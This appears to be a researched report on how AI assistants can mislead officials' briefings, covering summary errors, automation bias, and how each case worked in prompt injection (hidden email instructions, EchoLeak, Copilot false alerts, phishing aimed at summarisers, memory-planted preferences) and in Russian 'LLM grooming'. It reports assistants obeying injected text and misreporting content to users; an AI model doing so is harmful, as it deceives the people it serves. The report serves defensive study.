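The largest public test of what these assistants get wrong is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. DW, which took part, reported that journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

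| Assistant | Answers with at least one significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raised the headline figure to 45%; the other three assistants averaged about 34%. The most common fault was poor sourcing, such as a claim that the cited page did not support. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to an unrelated newspaper's video. An aide who saw the name Radio France but did not open the link would have thought the claim well founded.

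Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Where the errors fell may matter more to a leader's office, because the assistants did worst on fast-moving events and disputed claims, which is also where leaders most need briefings. For example, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

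The test has several weaknesses as a guide to briefing tools. The assistants had to find their own sources, whereas an official usually supplies the document. The questions included an instruction to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, so they have an interest in finding faults. The test also did not compare the assistants with human researchers given the same questions and a few seconds to answer.

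The rates are also out of date, because all four companies have since released much better models. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The share of questions the assistants declined to answer also fell, from 3% to 0.5%. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

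### Summaries that claim too much

Giving the assistant the right document removes some of these errors, but caveats can still disappear, some of them before the model receives the text. Redbox converted every document to plain text and ignored images, and DSIT warned that this could lose headings, tables and footnotes. Officials often put sample sizes or doubts about a source in footnotes.

DBT's version also selected text for the model by cutting documents into passages, scoring how closely each one matched the user's question, and passing on only those above a threshold. Suppose a minister's aide had asked it about the attaché's report on antibiotics. The passage predicting a halt to exports would match the question well. A passage two pages later about the contact's mixed record might score too low to reach the model. The model's summary could then be faithful to the passages it had received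 and still mislead the aide.

Models also drop caveats that are in the source text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about the people studied into claims about people in general, past-tense results into present-tense claims, or descriptions into recommendations. In one case, a treatment that "was safe and could be performed successfully" in the original became "a safe and effective treatment option" in the summary. The new wording adds a claim that the treatment works and drops the limitation to one trial.

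Most of the models often overgeneralised when summarising. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. An official who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore feel safer while getting a less careful text.

These models are old, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. But Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than earlier ones, while the BBC's figures improved. A model can get better at facts without getting better at preserving doubt, so a department would have to test separately for whether it preserves doubt.

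A summary can also change a text's tone without stating anything false, so a fact-check would not catch the change. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) found that models' summaries of product reviews and other texts changed the sentiment of the original in roughly a quarter of cases. An analyst's assessment that a negotiation "is going badly but might recover" could become "might recover despite difficulties".

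### Human summarisers

People have made all these errors too, so the fair comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work. The minister's analyst dropped the one-in-three figure without using AI, and the slide title about "conservatism" misled readers at NASA. Sumner and colleagues (2014) checked 462 press releases about health research from leading British universities and found that 40% contained more direct advice than the journal article did.

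Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of medical articles with summaries by experts. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If one expert summary in five overgeneralised, the models' rate would be about 55%. The experts wrote for doctors, who might act on a careless sentence, and an overworked aide would probably be less careful than these experts.

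Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, ran a test closer to government work in early 2024. It had Llama 2 70B and its own staff summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the staff 81% of the available marks and the model 47%. The model often missed nuance and context the task required. The test used only five documents, and Llama 2 was already well behind the best models of the time, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

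Current tools may do as well as people on narrower tasks. Consult's developers report that it has consistently matched human performance in their evaluations. It sorts consultation answers into themes, which is easier than judging which answers a minister needs to hear about but still takes people a lot of time. The UK's central government receives about 23 million answers a year, and reading them takes about 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. Officials therefore have roughly a minute and a half for each answer. People working at that speed will also miss things, and will probably apply the categories differently from one day to the next.

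The main argument for the tools is that they save time. The ministry's analyst in the antibiotics case kept six of her forty reports, and an assistant could have searched all forty for connections she missed. DBT's submission checker can flag a weak argument before the minister sees it. Its interface now cites the exact page, so officials can return to the source more quickly.

In 2024 the UK Home Office tested AI summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, with some of the caseworkers who decide asylum claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that these caseworkers reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than colleagues without the summaries. Quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share from both groups.

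That second result is weaker than it looks, because specialists had checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw them. The pilot shows only that checked summaries did no detectable harm. At the pilot's error rate, about one case in eleven would come with a faulty summary if the Home Office dropped the check. Only 26 users answered the pilot's survey, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries they saw.

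The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said this reduced the time they saved. Lawyers cited by EIN, an immigration law information service, object that the tools "create new text" for the official to consider instead of just organising the applicant's words. An index would not attribute statements to applicants that they never made, though it could still omit an answer. The government told Parliament in 2026 that it had not yet put the summarisation tool into operational use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

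### Whether readers adopt the slant

The caseworkers who gave interviews said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what influences them, so experiments that vary the advice and record what people then do provide better evidence.

Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the reviews. This is direct evidence that a change of framing in a summary can affect what readers choose, though shoppers have less reason than ministers to look beyond a summary.

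*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) used a task closer to a leader's. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. In one exercise, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They discussed their choices with a chatbot and could then revise them. Without telling the participants, the researchers had given some of the chatbots a liberal slant and others a conservative one. People moved their budgets toward their chatbot's slant, even when it went against their own party. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak. Because the slant was deliberate, an ordinary assistant's accidental bias would probably have a smaller effect.

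Neither group consisted of professionals doing their own jobs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made some of these suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
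| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a bad suggestion. A minister who reads only a summary can't check it against the source, as the radiologists could with the image.

Evidence from officials is somewhat more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found that they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had recently been found to have wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The experiment also compared only the two sources of advice, so it does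 not rule out that officials defer too much to both and would adopt the mistakes in an AI summary as readily as those in a trusted colleague's.

None of these experiments followed a real briefing through to a real decision. They make it likely that a slanted summary influences its reader, but they give no usable estimate of how much it would influence a minister who also hears from advisers and opponents and remembers the last briefing.

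### One error in many offices

A careless aide misleads one minister, but an AI model with the same fault can mislead every minister whose staff use it. Suppose three ministers meet to decide on the antibiotic stockpile, and each has a 10% chance of receiving a summary that wrongly leaves out the crucial doubt. If three aides write the summaries and make mistakes independently, the chance that all three ministers are misinformed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the same tool writes all three summaries and always makes the same mistake on the same document, the chance is one in ten.

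| Ministers misinformed | Three independent aides | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One or two | 27% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% |

The average number of misinformed ministers is the same in both columns, and the shared tool leaves more meetings free of error. But with separate aides, someone at the table almost always has the correct version and can object. When the shared tool is wrong, the same error appears in every minister's briefing, and the ministers take the agreement as confirmation. Anyone who managed to manipulate the tool could also reach every minister.

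Real offices fall between the two columns. Aides read the same newspapers and cables, and Curveball's story spread through several American agencies without any AI. Users of one tool also ask it different questions and get different answers. Redbox offered a choice of models from three companies, but Claude 3 Sonnet generated all the text in DBT's version. In 2025 Consult, Parlex and Lex, which searches legislation, all relied on OpenAI's models, according to *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*.

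A shared tool is easier to repair because its developers can correct a known fault for all users at once, but they can also introduce a new fault just as widely. The Redbox team typically released a new version more than once a week, so an official who had tested the tool one month could not assume it would treat the same document the same way the next.

Buying AI tools from several companies gives limited protection against errors, because different companies' models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A prime minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a briefing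 may therefore get the same errors again if an aide used a similar model to write it.

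## Hidden instructions in what an AI assistant reads

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in something an AI assistant will read. The outsider can then choose what the assistant gets wrong, which nobody does when it makes an ordinary error. Researchers have made this work in laboratories and in widely used products, and criminals and advertisers have tried it on real users. There is no publicly known case in which it changed a decision by a minister, a board or a regulator.

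### Why a stranger's text can act as an instruction

When an aide asks an AI assistant to summarise an email from a stranger, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the aide's request and the email into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model therefore receives the aide's request and the stranger's text in the same form. It writes the summary by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the sequence.

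Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This often works, but it depends on the model's training, and nothing in the software guarantees that the model will ignore the instructions every time.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a customer types as their name, an attacker can type a command instead, and the database will carry it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as completely as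 SQL injection.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its access on the attacker's behalf. If an assistant can read a minister's mail, a stranger may be able to use that access by writing to the minister. Developers can make such attacks less likely and limit the damage. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

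Human aides can be fooled too, but the attacker usually has to impersonate somebody. The North Korean operators who wanted analysis from American experts had to pose as colleagues, because an expert would not have written a report on the orders of an unknown sender. An AI assistant may follow an instruction without any sign that the sender had the right to give it.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the people attacking a model were usually typing into it themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the instructions are hidden in material the model reads. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. They expected attackers to use it to steal data from email assistants, plant instructions in an assistant's memory and produce false summaries. They described language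 models as an "intermediate layer" between users and information, the position that aides and analysts occupy in a briefing chain.

Greshake and colleagues thought the danger would be greatest when users had trouble checking the answer, for example because the source was very long or in a foreign language. A minister's staff have the most reason to use an assistant for those documents.

### Forcepoint's test of an email summariser

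*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, published by the security company Forcepoint in August 2026, describes a small laboratory test by Gibney, one of the company's researchers. Gibney built a simple email summariser on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and wrote two versions of an invented business email. They looked almost identical to a human reader, but one also contained an instruction for the summariser. He decided which facts to look for, then ran each version through the summariser ten times.

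| What the summary stated | Original email | Altered email |
|---|---|---|
| A false amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A false date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name of the person in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

This was a complete integrity failure. The false amount was more than five times the real one, and none of the ten summaries gave any sign that the email contained anything else. An aide who read the email would have noticed the error, but a leader who saw only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it. The emails and the mailbox existed only for the test, so no decision maker was involved.

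The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Gibney ran the model at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its choice of words, so the ten runs on each email were closer to one test than to ten independent ones. Even ten independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 69%. Gibney also used only one message and one model, and he left out all the usual safeguards, which he notes is the most vulnerable way to build such a system. He expected other models to behave similarly under those conditions but did not test any. His result shows how badly a summary can fail without alerting its reader, but it does not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

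Gibney then tried emails containing forged correspondence. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that such forgeries could alter a summary even when the email contained no hidden text and nothing that resembled a command. An assistant that never followed a stranger's instructions could therefore still repeat false claims from a stranger's email. The same forgery might also fool an aide who read every word of it.

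### Flaws in Microsoft's Copilot

Researchers have also found weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot, one of the commercial assistants available to government staff.

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An attacker could have sent someone an email that caused Copilot to send private information back to the attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. Asking Copilot a question on a related subject could trigger the attack.

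EchoLeak put confidential information at risk, including what users had told Copilot in earlier conversations. An aide's questions to an assistant can reveal which options a minister is considering. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. Nobody is known to have used it against a real victim.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the attack on Copilot the first "real-world" attack of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product already on the market. It is stronger evidence than Forcepoint's test in one respect, because it got past several safeguards, including a filter designed to catch injected instructions, whereas Forcepoint's summariser had none.

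The next findings concerned integrity. In January 2026 the security company Permiso told Microsoft that text in an email could influence Copilot's summary of it. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes how Permiso's researchers got Copilot to add a false security alert to an otherwise normal summary. The alert included a link for the user to click. In some tests Copilot also looked up the user's recent internal messages. Clicking the link could have sent those messages to an attacker, so the flaw also threatened confidentiality.

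The results depended on where the user asked for the summary. The "Summarize" button in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, sometimes detected the problem and stopped, but its behaviour became less predictable with longer and more realistic emails. The Copilot chat panel in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and meetings, was the most likely to include the attacker's text. An office that tested one of these and found it safe might have wrongly assumed that the others were safe too.

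Microsoft reproduced the problem within days and finished fixing it on 11 March, 47 days after Permiso's report. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Permiso's researchers stressed they had no sign of widespread exploitation. No decision maker is known to have received a false summary because of the flaw.

Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told Underhill that the false alert became much more convincing once it appeared in Copilot's own panel. He argued that users have learned to distrust suspicious emails but not AI summaries. That is plausible, but Permiso reports no experiment with readers. The experiment with Dutch civil servants doesn't settle the question, because it compared an algorithm with a human expert, not with an email from a stranger.

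### How common injected instructions are on the web

Most of the companies that report these attacks, including Forcepoint, Aim Security, Permiso and Barracuda, sell protection against them and benefit if customers worry about prompt injection. This gives little reason to doubt the Copilot findings, since Microsoft confirmed both flaws and had no interest in inventing them. There is more reason to be cautious about how common the attacks are, because a company can publish a striking example without revealing how many ordinary emails it searched to find it.

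*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026), a study from outside the security industry, measures how many web pages contain injected instructions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses that a public archive had collected in October 2025, looking for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude pages that only discussed prompt injection. This left 9,676 pages containing injected instructions, or about eight per million addresses searched.

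Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. More than half were meant to disrupt whatever AI system read them, mostly by making it produce nonsense. About a quarter were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work. Roughly a tenth promoted a product, a website or a person, including 48 that promoted job applicants. Only 13 were meant to extract private information. On most of the archived pages, the site's own operator had added the instructions, often apparently to hinder programs that collect web content without permission.

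Page counts can exaggerate how many people are hiding instructions for AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues found 542 instructions telling AI systems to cite a particular source, but all of them were on two websites.

They also tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 results, or 1.6%.

| Type of model | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the instruction |
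|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The low rates are partly misleading, because some pages were too long for the models to process. In the two longest formats, between a fifth and a quarter of runs ended in an error, which doesn't show that the models resisted the hidden instructions. Plain text produced few errors and the highest success rates, at 8% for the small models and 2.4% to 3.4% for the others. It removes the layout and formatting that might help a model infer that a passage isn't visible on the page. Redbox may have lost such clues, as well as footnotes, when it converted documents to plain text.

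In six runs, a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway. A warning in a summary therefore does not guarantee that the rest is sound.

Forcepoint's ten out of ten and this 1.6% come from very different tests. Gibney wrote his email for one summariser that had no safeguards, while most of the instructions on the web were written for any program that visited. An aide's AI assistant encounters the general kind when it browses, but someone who wanted to mislead a minister would tailor the instructions to the minister's office.

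The risk from ordinary browsing appears to be small. An assistant that read 100,000 randomly chosen web pages a year would come across 0.8 pages with injected instructions. If it followed 3% of those instructions, it would follow one about once in 40 years, and many of them would produce obvious nonsense. This is a rough lower estimate, because the search covered only known phrases and would have missed instructions in other languages or unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Even a tenfold increase would mean the assistant followed an injected instruction about once in four years.

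The calculation does not apply to an office's inbox. Private mail is not in a public web archive, and an attacker can email the assistant's user directly without waiting for the assistant to find a page.

### Barracuda's phishing campaign

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a phishing campaign that the email security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. Each message combined an ordinary lure for the recipient with a hidden instruction for the AI assistant that might summarise the inbox. The sample Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence and came from a public body's address.

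Opening the attachment would have exposed the recipient to password theft or malicious software. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as legitimate or urgent. The attackers were therefore trying to cause an integrity failure that would lead to a confidentiality failure. An aide who lets an assistant decide which emails deserve attention would be relying on the attacker's assessment of the message.

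Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino's account describes what the instruction could make an assistant do, but reports no case of an assistant doing it or a recipient being deceived. Attackers value public bodies' addresses because email filters tend to trust them, so the use of one here doesn't show that officials were the targets. The campaign is good evidence that criminals consider assistants worth attacking, but no decision maker is known to have been affected.

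Barracuda also described an invoice email containing instructions for the summarising assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. This is closer to influencing a decision, because an employee who followed the summary would have sent the company's money to the attacker. Mascellino reports no resulting loss. In July 2025 Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported emails carrying malicious instructions for assistants, so the method was at least a year old by the October campaign.

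A successful attack might leave little evidence. Forcepoint's false summaries looked normal. If an office keeps an email but not its summary, it cannot later find out what the aide was told.

### Companies that plant preferences in an assistant's memory

Many assistants store facts about their users and apply them in later conversations, so an aide who wants British spelling only has to ask for it once. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using this memory to promote themselves. Their websites offered a button for summarising the page with the visitor's AI assistant. Clicking it also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

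Microsoft's researchers found 50 different examples from 31 companies over 60 days while reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

These were attempts to cause an integrity failure, and their success is uncertain. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, but it gives no success rates. It also does not say how many links it reviewed, so the 50 examples cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is. Microsoft sells Copilot and security software, which gives it reasons to emphasise the threat and to present its own assistant as well protected. It says that several behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred when its researchers tried to reproduce them.

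Microsoft's report opens with a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because an AI assistant recommends a supplier whose button the finance chief clicked weeks before. Microsoft calls the story hypothetical but adds that it "isn't a thought experiment", because companies are making such attempts. It does not identify any executive whose decision they changed.

Khodayari and colleagues found the same commercial motive in their independent data, where about 1,500 instructions tried to improve somebody's reputation. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) predicted in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* that the practice is "going to be big business." Companies already pay to appear higher in search results, and influencing an assistant that prepares an official's shortlist of suppliers could be worth more to them than a higher search ranking.

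An instruction injected through one email might distort that day's briefing. A preference planted in an AI assistant's memory could matter more to a leader's office, because it could distort every briefing on the subject until somebody finds and deletes it. In June, Microsoft (2026) pointed out that an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt if the assistant has no memory, whereas memory lets outsiders shape its behaviour gradually or influence it later.

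In the invented antibiotics case, suppose the minister's aide clicks such a button on a drug wholesaler's website, and the assistant stores the wholesaler as a trusted source on medicine supplies. Months later the aide asks how large a stockpile the ministry needs. The assistant relies on the wholesaler's figures, which are 18 days' supply too high. Unlike the minister in Crawford and Sobel's model, neither the aide nor the minister knows about the bias, so they accept the figure and the ministry buys that much too much.

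The wholesaler has also avoided the constraints on an ordinary lobbyist, who has to ask for a meeting and usually says who is paying. The aide could find the preference in the assistant's stored memories, which most assistants let users view, but would first need a reason to look.

### Binance's in-house AI tool

An assistant that can do more than summarise may be useful to attackers in other ways. In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Nine days earlier, they had used an engineer's compromised computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two more developers. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) bases this account on the company's incident report.

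It is unclear from press accounts whether the hackers injected instructions into the tool or used it with the engineer's permissions. Nobody is reported to have given Binance's managers false information. The theft involved unauthorised access, so it was closer to a failure of confidentiality than of integrity, and it did not depend on misleading a decision maker.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the attack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the victim's AI tool the only new element. He told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps were classic methods and that "none of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now" (*Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

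Zhao meant the AI that helps attackers, while Segal meant the AI that their victims install. Both men have an interest in how the attack is explained. Segal's company makes software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, and the hackers had held a fake job interview by video. Zhao's explanation draws attention away from Binance's own controls.

Segal's account fits the published sequence of events better, since the only AI that Constantin describes in the attack belonged to Binance. But he does not show that the tool was essential. The hackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two developers without the tool. To settle the question, investigators would have to publish what the hackers asked the tool to do, what it had permission to do, and whether the hackers could have done the same things directly through the engineer's account.

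## Planted web pages and mass-produced letters

Someone can influence a decision maker by filling the web with false articles, or an inbox with letters from one campaign, even if the intermediary accurately summarises what is there. Hiding instructions in a document, by contrast, works only if the AI assistant follows them against its user's wishes.

### The Pravda network

Since April 2022 a group of websites called the Pravda network has republished claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators on pages that look like ordinary news. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) counts nearly 300 active sites, which published 6.3 million articles in 2025.

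Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month in early 2025, according to a NewsGuard report that the AI Incident Database republished. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, inferred that the network probably aimed its articles at AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). An article can reach an AI assistant through the text used to train its model or through a web search the assistant runs while answering a question. The search route is easier to observe because the assistant often cites the page.

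John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that promoting Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His claim is evidence of ambition, but propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their reach, such as justifying their budgets.

NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells data on false claims, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 of the network's false claims, in three ways each. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that 33% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48% corrected it and 18% gave no judgment. One question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Six of the ten chatbots explained the ban as if it were real, although Zelensky had not banned Truth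 Social and it had never been available in Ukraine.

A university study soon produced a much lower figure. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question from Britain and Switzerland (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

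Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of question, and each question produced 32 answers.

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

A chatbot that searches for a broad claim finds plenty of good reporting, but a Pravda page may be the only close match for an obscure one. Researchers call a subject with few reliable sources a "data void". Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained the Pravda citations better than successful grooming did.

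The overall result of a test therefore depends on how many of its questions fall into data voids. If that share is s, and a chatbot repeats false claims at rate v inside the voids and rate c elsewhere, then:

overall rate = s × v + (1 − s) × c

The same chatbot can get very different results, all of them accurate, depending on how many of a test's questions concern data voids. Suppose it repeats 30% of false claims in data voids and 1% of the others. Its result would be 30% if all the questions concerned data voids, 15.5% if half did, and 1.6% if one in 50 did.

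The choice of questions explains only part of the difference between 33% and 5%. Much of the rest probably comes from NewsGuard's malign prompts and its scoring. A third of its prompts imitated a "malign actor" who wanted the chatbot to produce misinformation, which an aide looking for facts would not do. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a caveat urging caution. The two studies were much closer on how often chatbots cited the network. Of NewsGuard's 450 answers, 56 (12%) linked to false Pravda stories, compared with the 9% that Alyukov and colleagues found using NewsGuard's questions.

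The explanation based on data voids is also consistent with deliberate planting by the network. An invented event starts out as a data void, because no reputable journalist has covered something that never happened. A network that publishes millions of articles repeating such inventions will often have the only pages about them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. Successful planting would therefore also produce citations that cluster on obscure questions. The study is stronger evidence against the bolder theory that the network has changed what chatbots say about the war in general.

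Some gaps exist because publishers keep AI companies out. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block the programs that collect text for AI, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to use. An AI assistant may therefore miss a correction that a minister's aide could read in a newspaper the office subscribes to.

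### Newer tests of chatbots

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reports the largest measurement so far. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

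Two months earlier the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, had tested only data voids. Its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers on such claims. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

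GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The answers ranged from an unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence that it had. An aide who asked only once would have no way of knowing that a second answer might contradict the first.

These results are compatible with Greene and Shapiro's because the questions were so different. The British think tank Demos studied an intermediate case, claims spread by a Russian group under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified those claims.

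Small tests can also suggest changes that did not happen. Marchl and colleagues reported that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users' questions in April 2026, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. They called this a sharp increase from earlier tests, in which Claude cited such media in 4% of answers. But the 95% confidence interval for three out of 20 runs from about 3% to 38%, which includes 4%, so the rate may not have changed.

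The wording of a question, as well as its subject, affects how often chatbots cite Russian sources. In one study, they did so in response to 11% of neutral questions, 18% of biased ones and 24% of openly manipulative ones, according to The Insider. An aide whose minister already believes that something happened may ask an assistant why it happened, leaving the assistant to challenge the premise.

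For a leader's office, the alternative to a chatbot is often an ordinary web search. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared the two using 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The six chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the results themselves.

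Google objected that such questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair point about the public, but a minister's staff are more likely to need an assistant for questions about a remote village or a little-known company than about front-page news. Reliable pages on such subjects are scarce, so the staff's questions may fall into data voids more often than other people's, though they can also consult embassies and intelligence agencies. No published test has tracked whether a planted article reaches a government briefing.

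A warning in a chatbot's answer may be left out when the answer is summarized for a decision maker. NPR asked Meta AI about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The chatbot attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. An aide who cut that answer to one line for a minister would probably keep the magazine's name and omit the lack of confirmation.

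### How congressional offices count letters

Planted articles give decision makers false information about events. Mass-produced letters can mislead them about how many people hold an opinion.

Congressional offices usually log letters, emails and calls in a database, with the sender's name and address, the subject, and the sender's position on it. Staff check the address because members mainly want to hear from people they represent. Staff also group letters that share a campaign's wording and answer them with a standard reply. The member may then see a tally, say 400 against a bill and 150 for it, along with a few letters an aide found striking.

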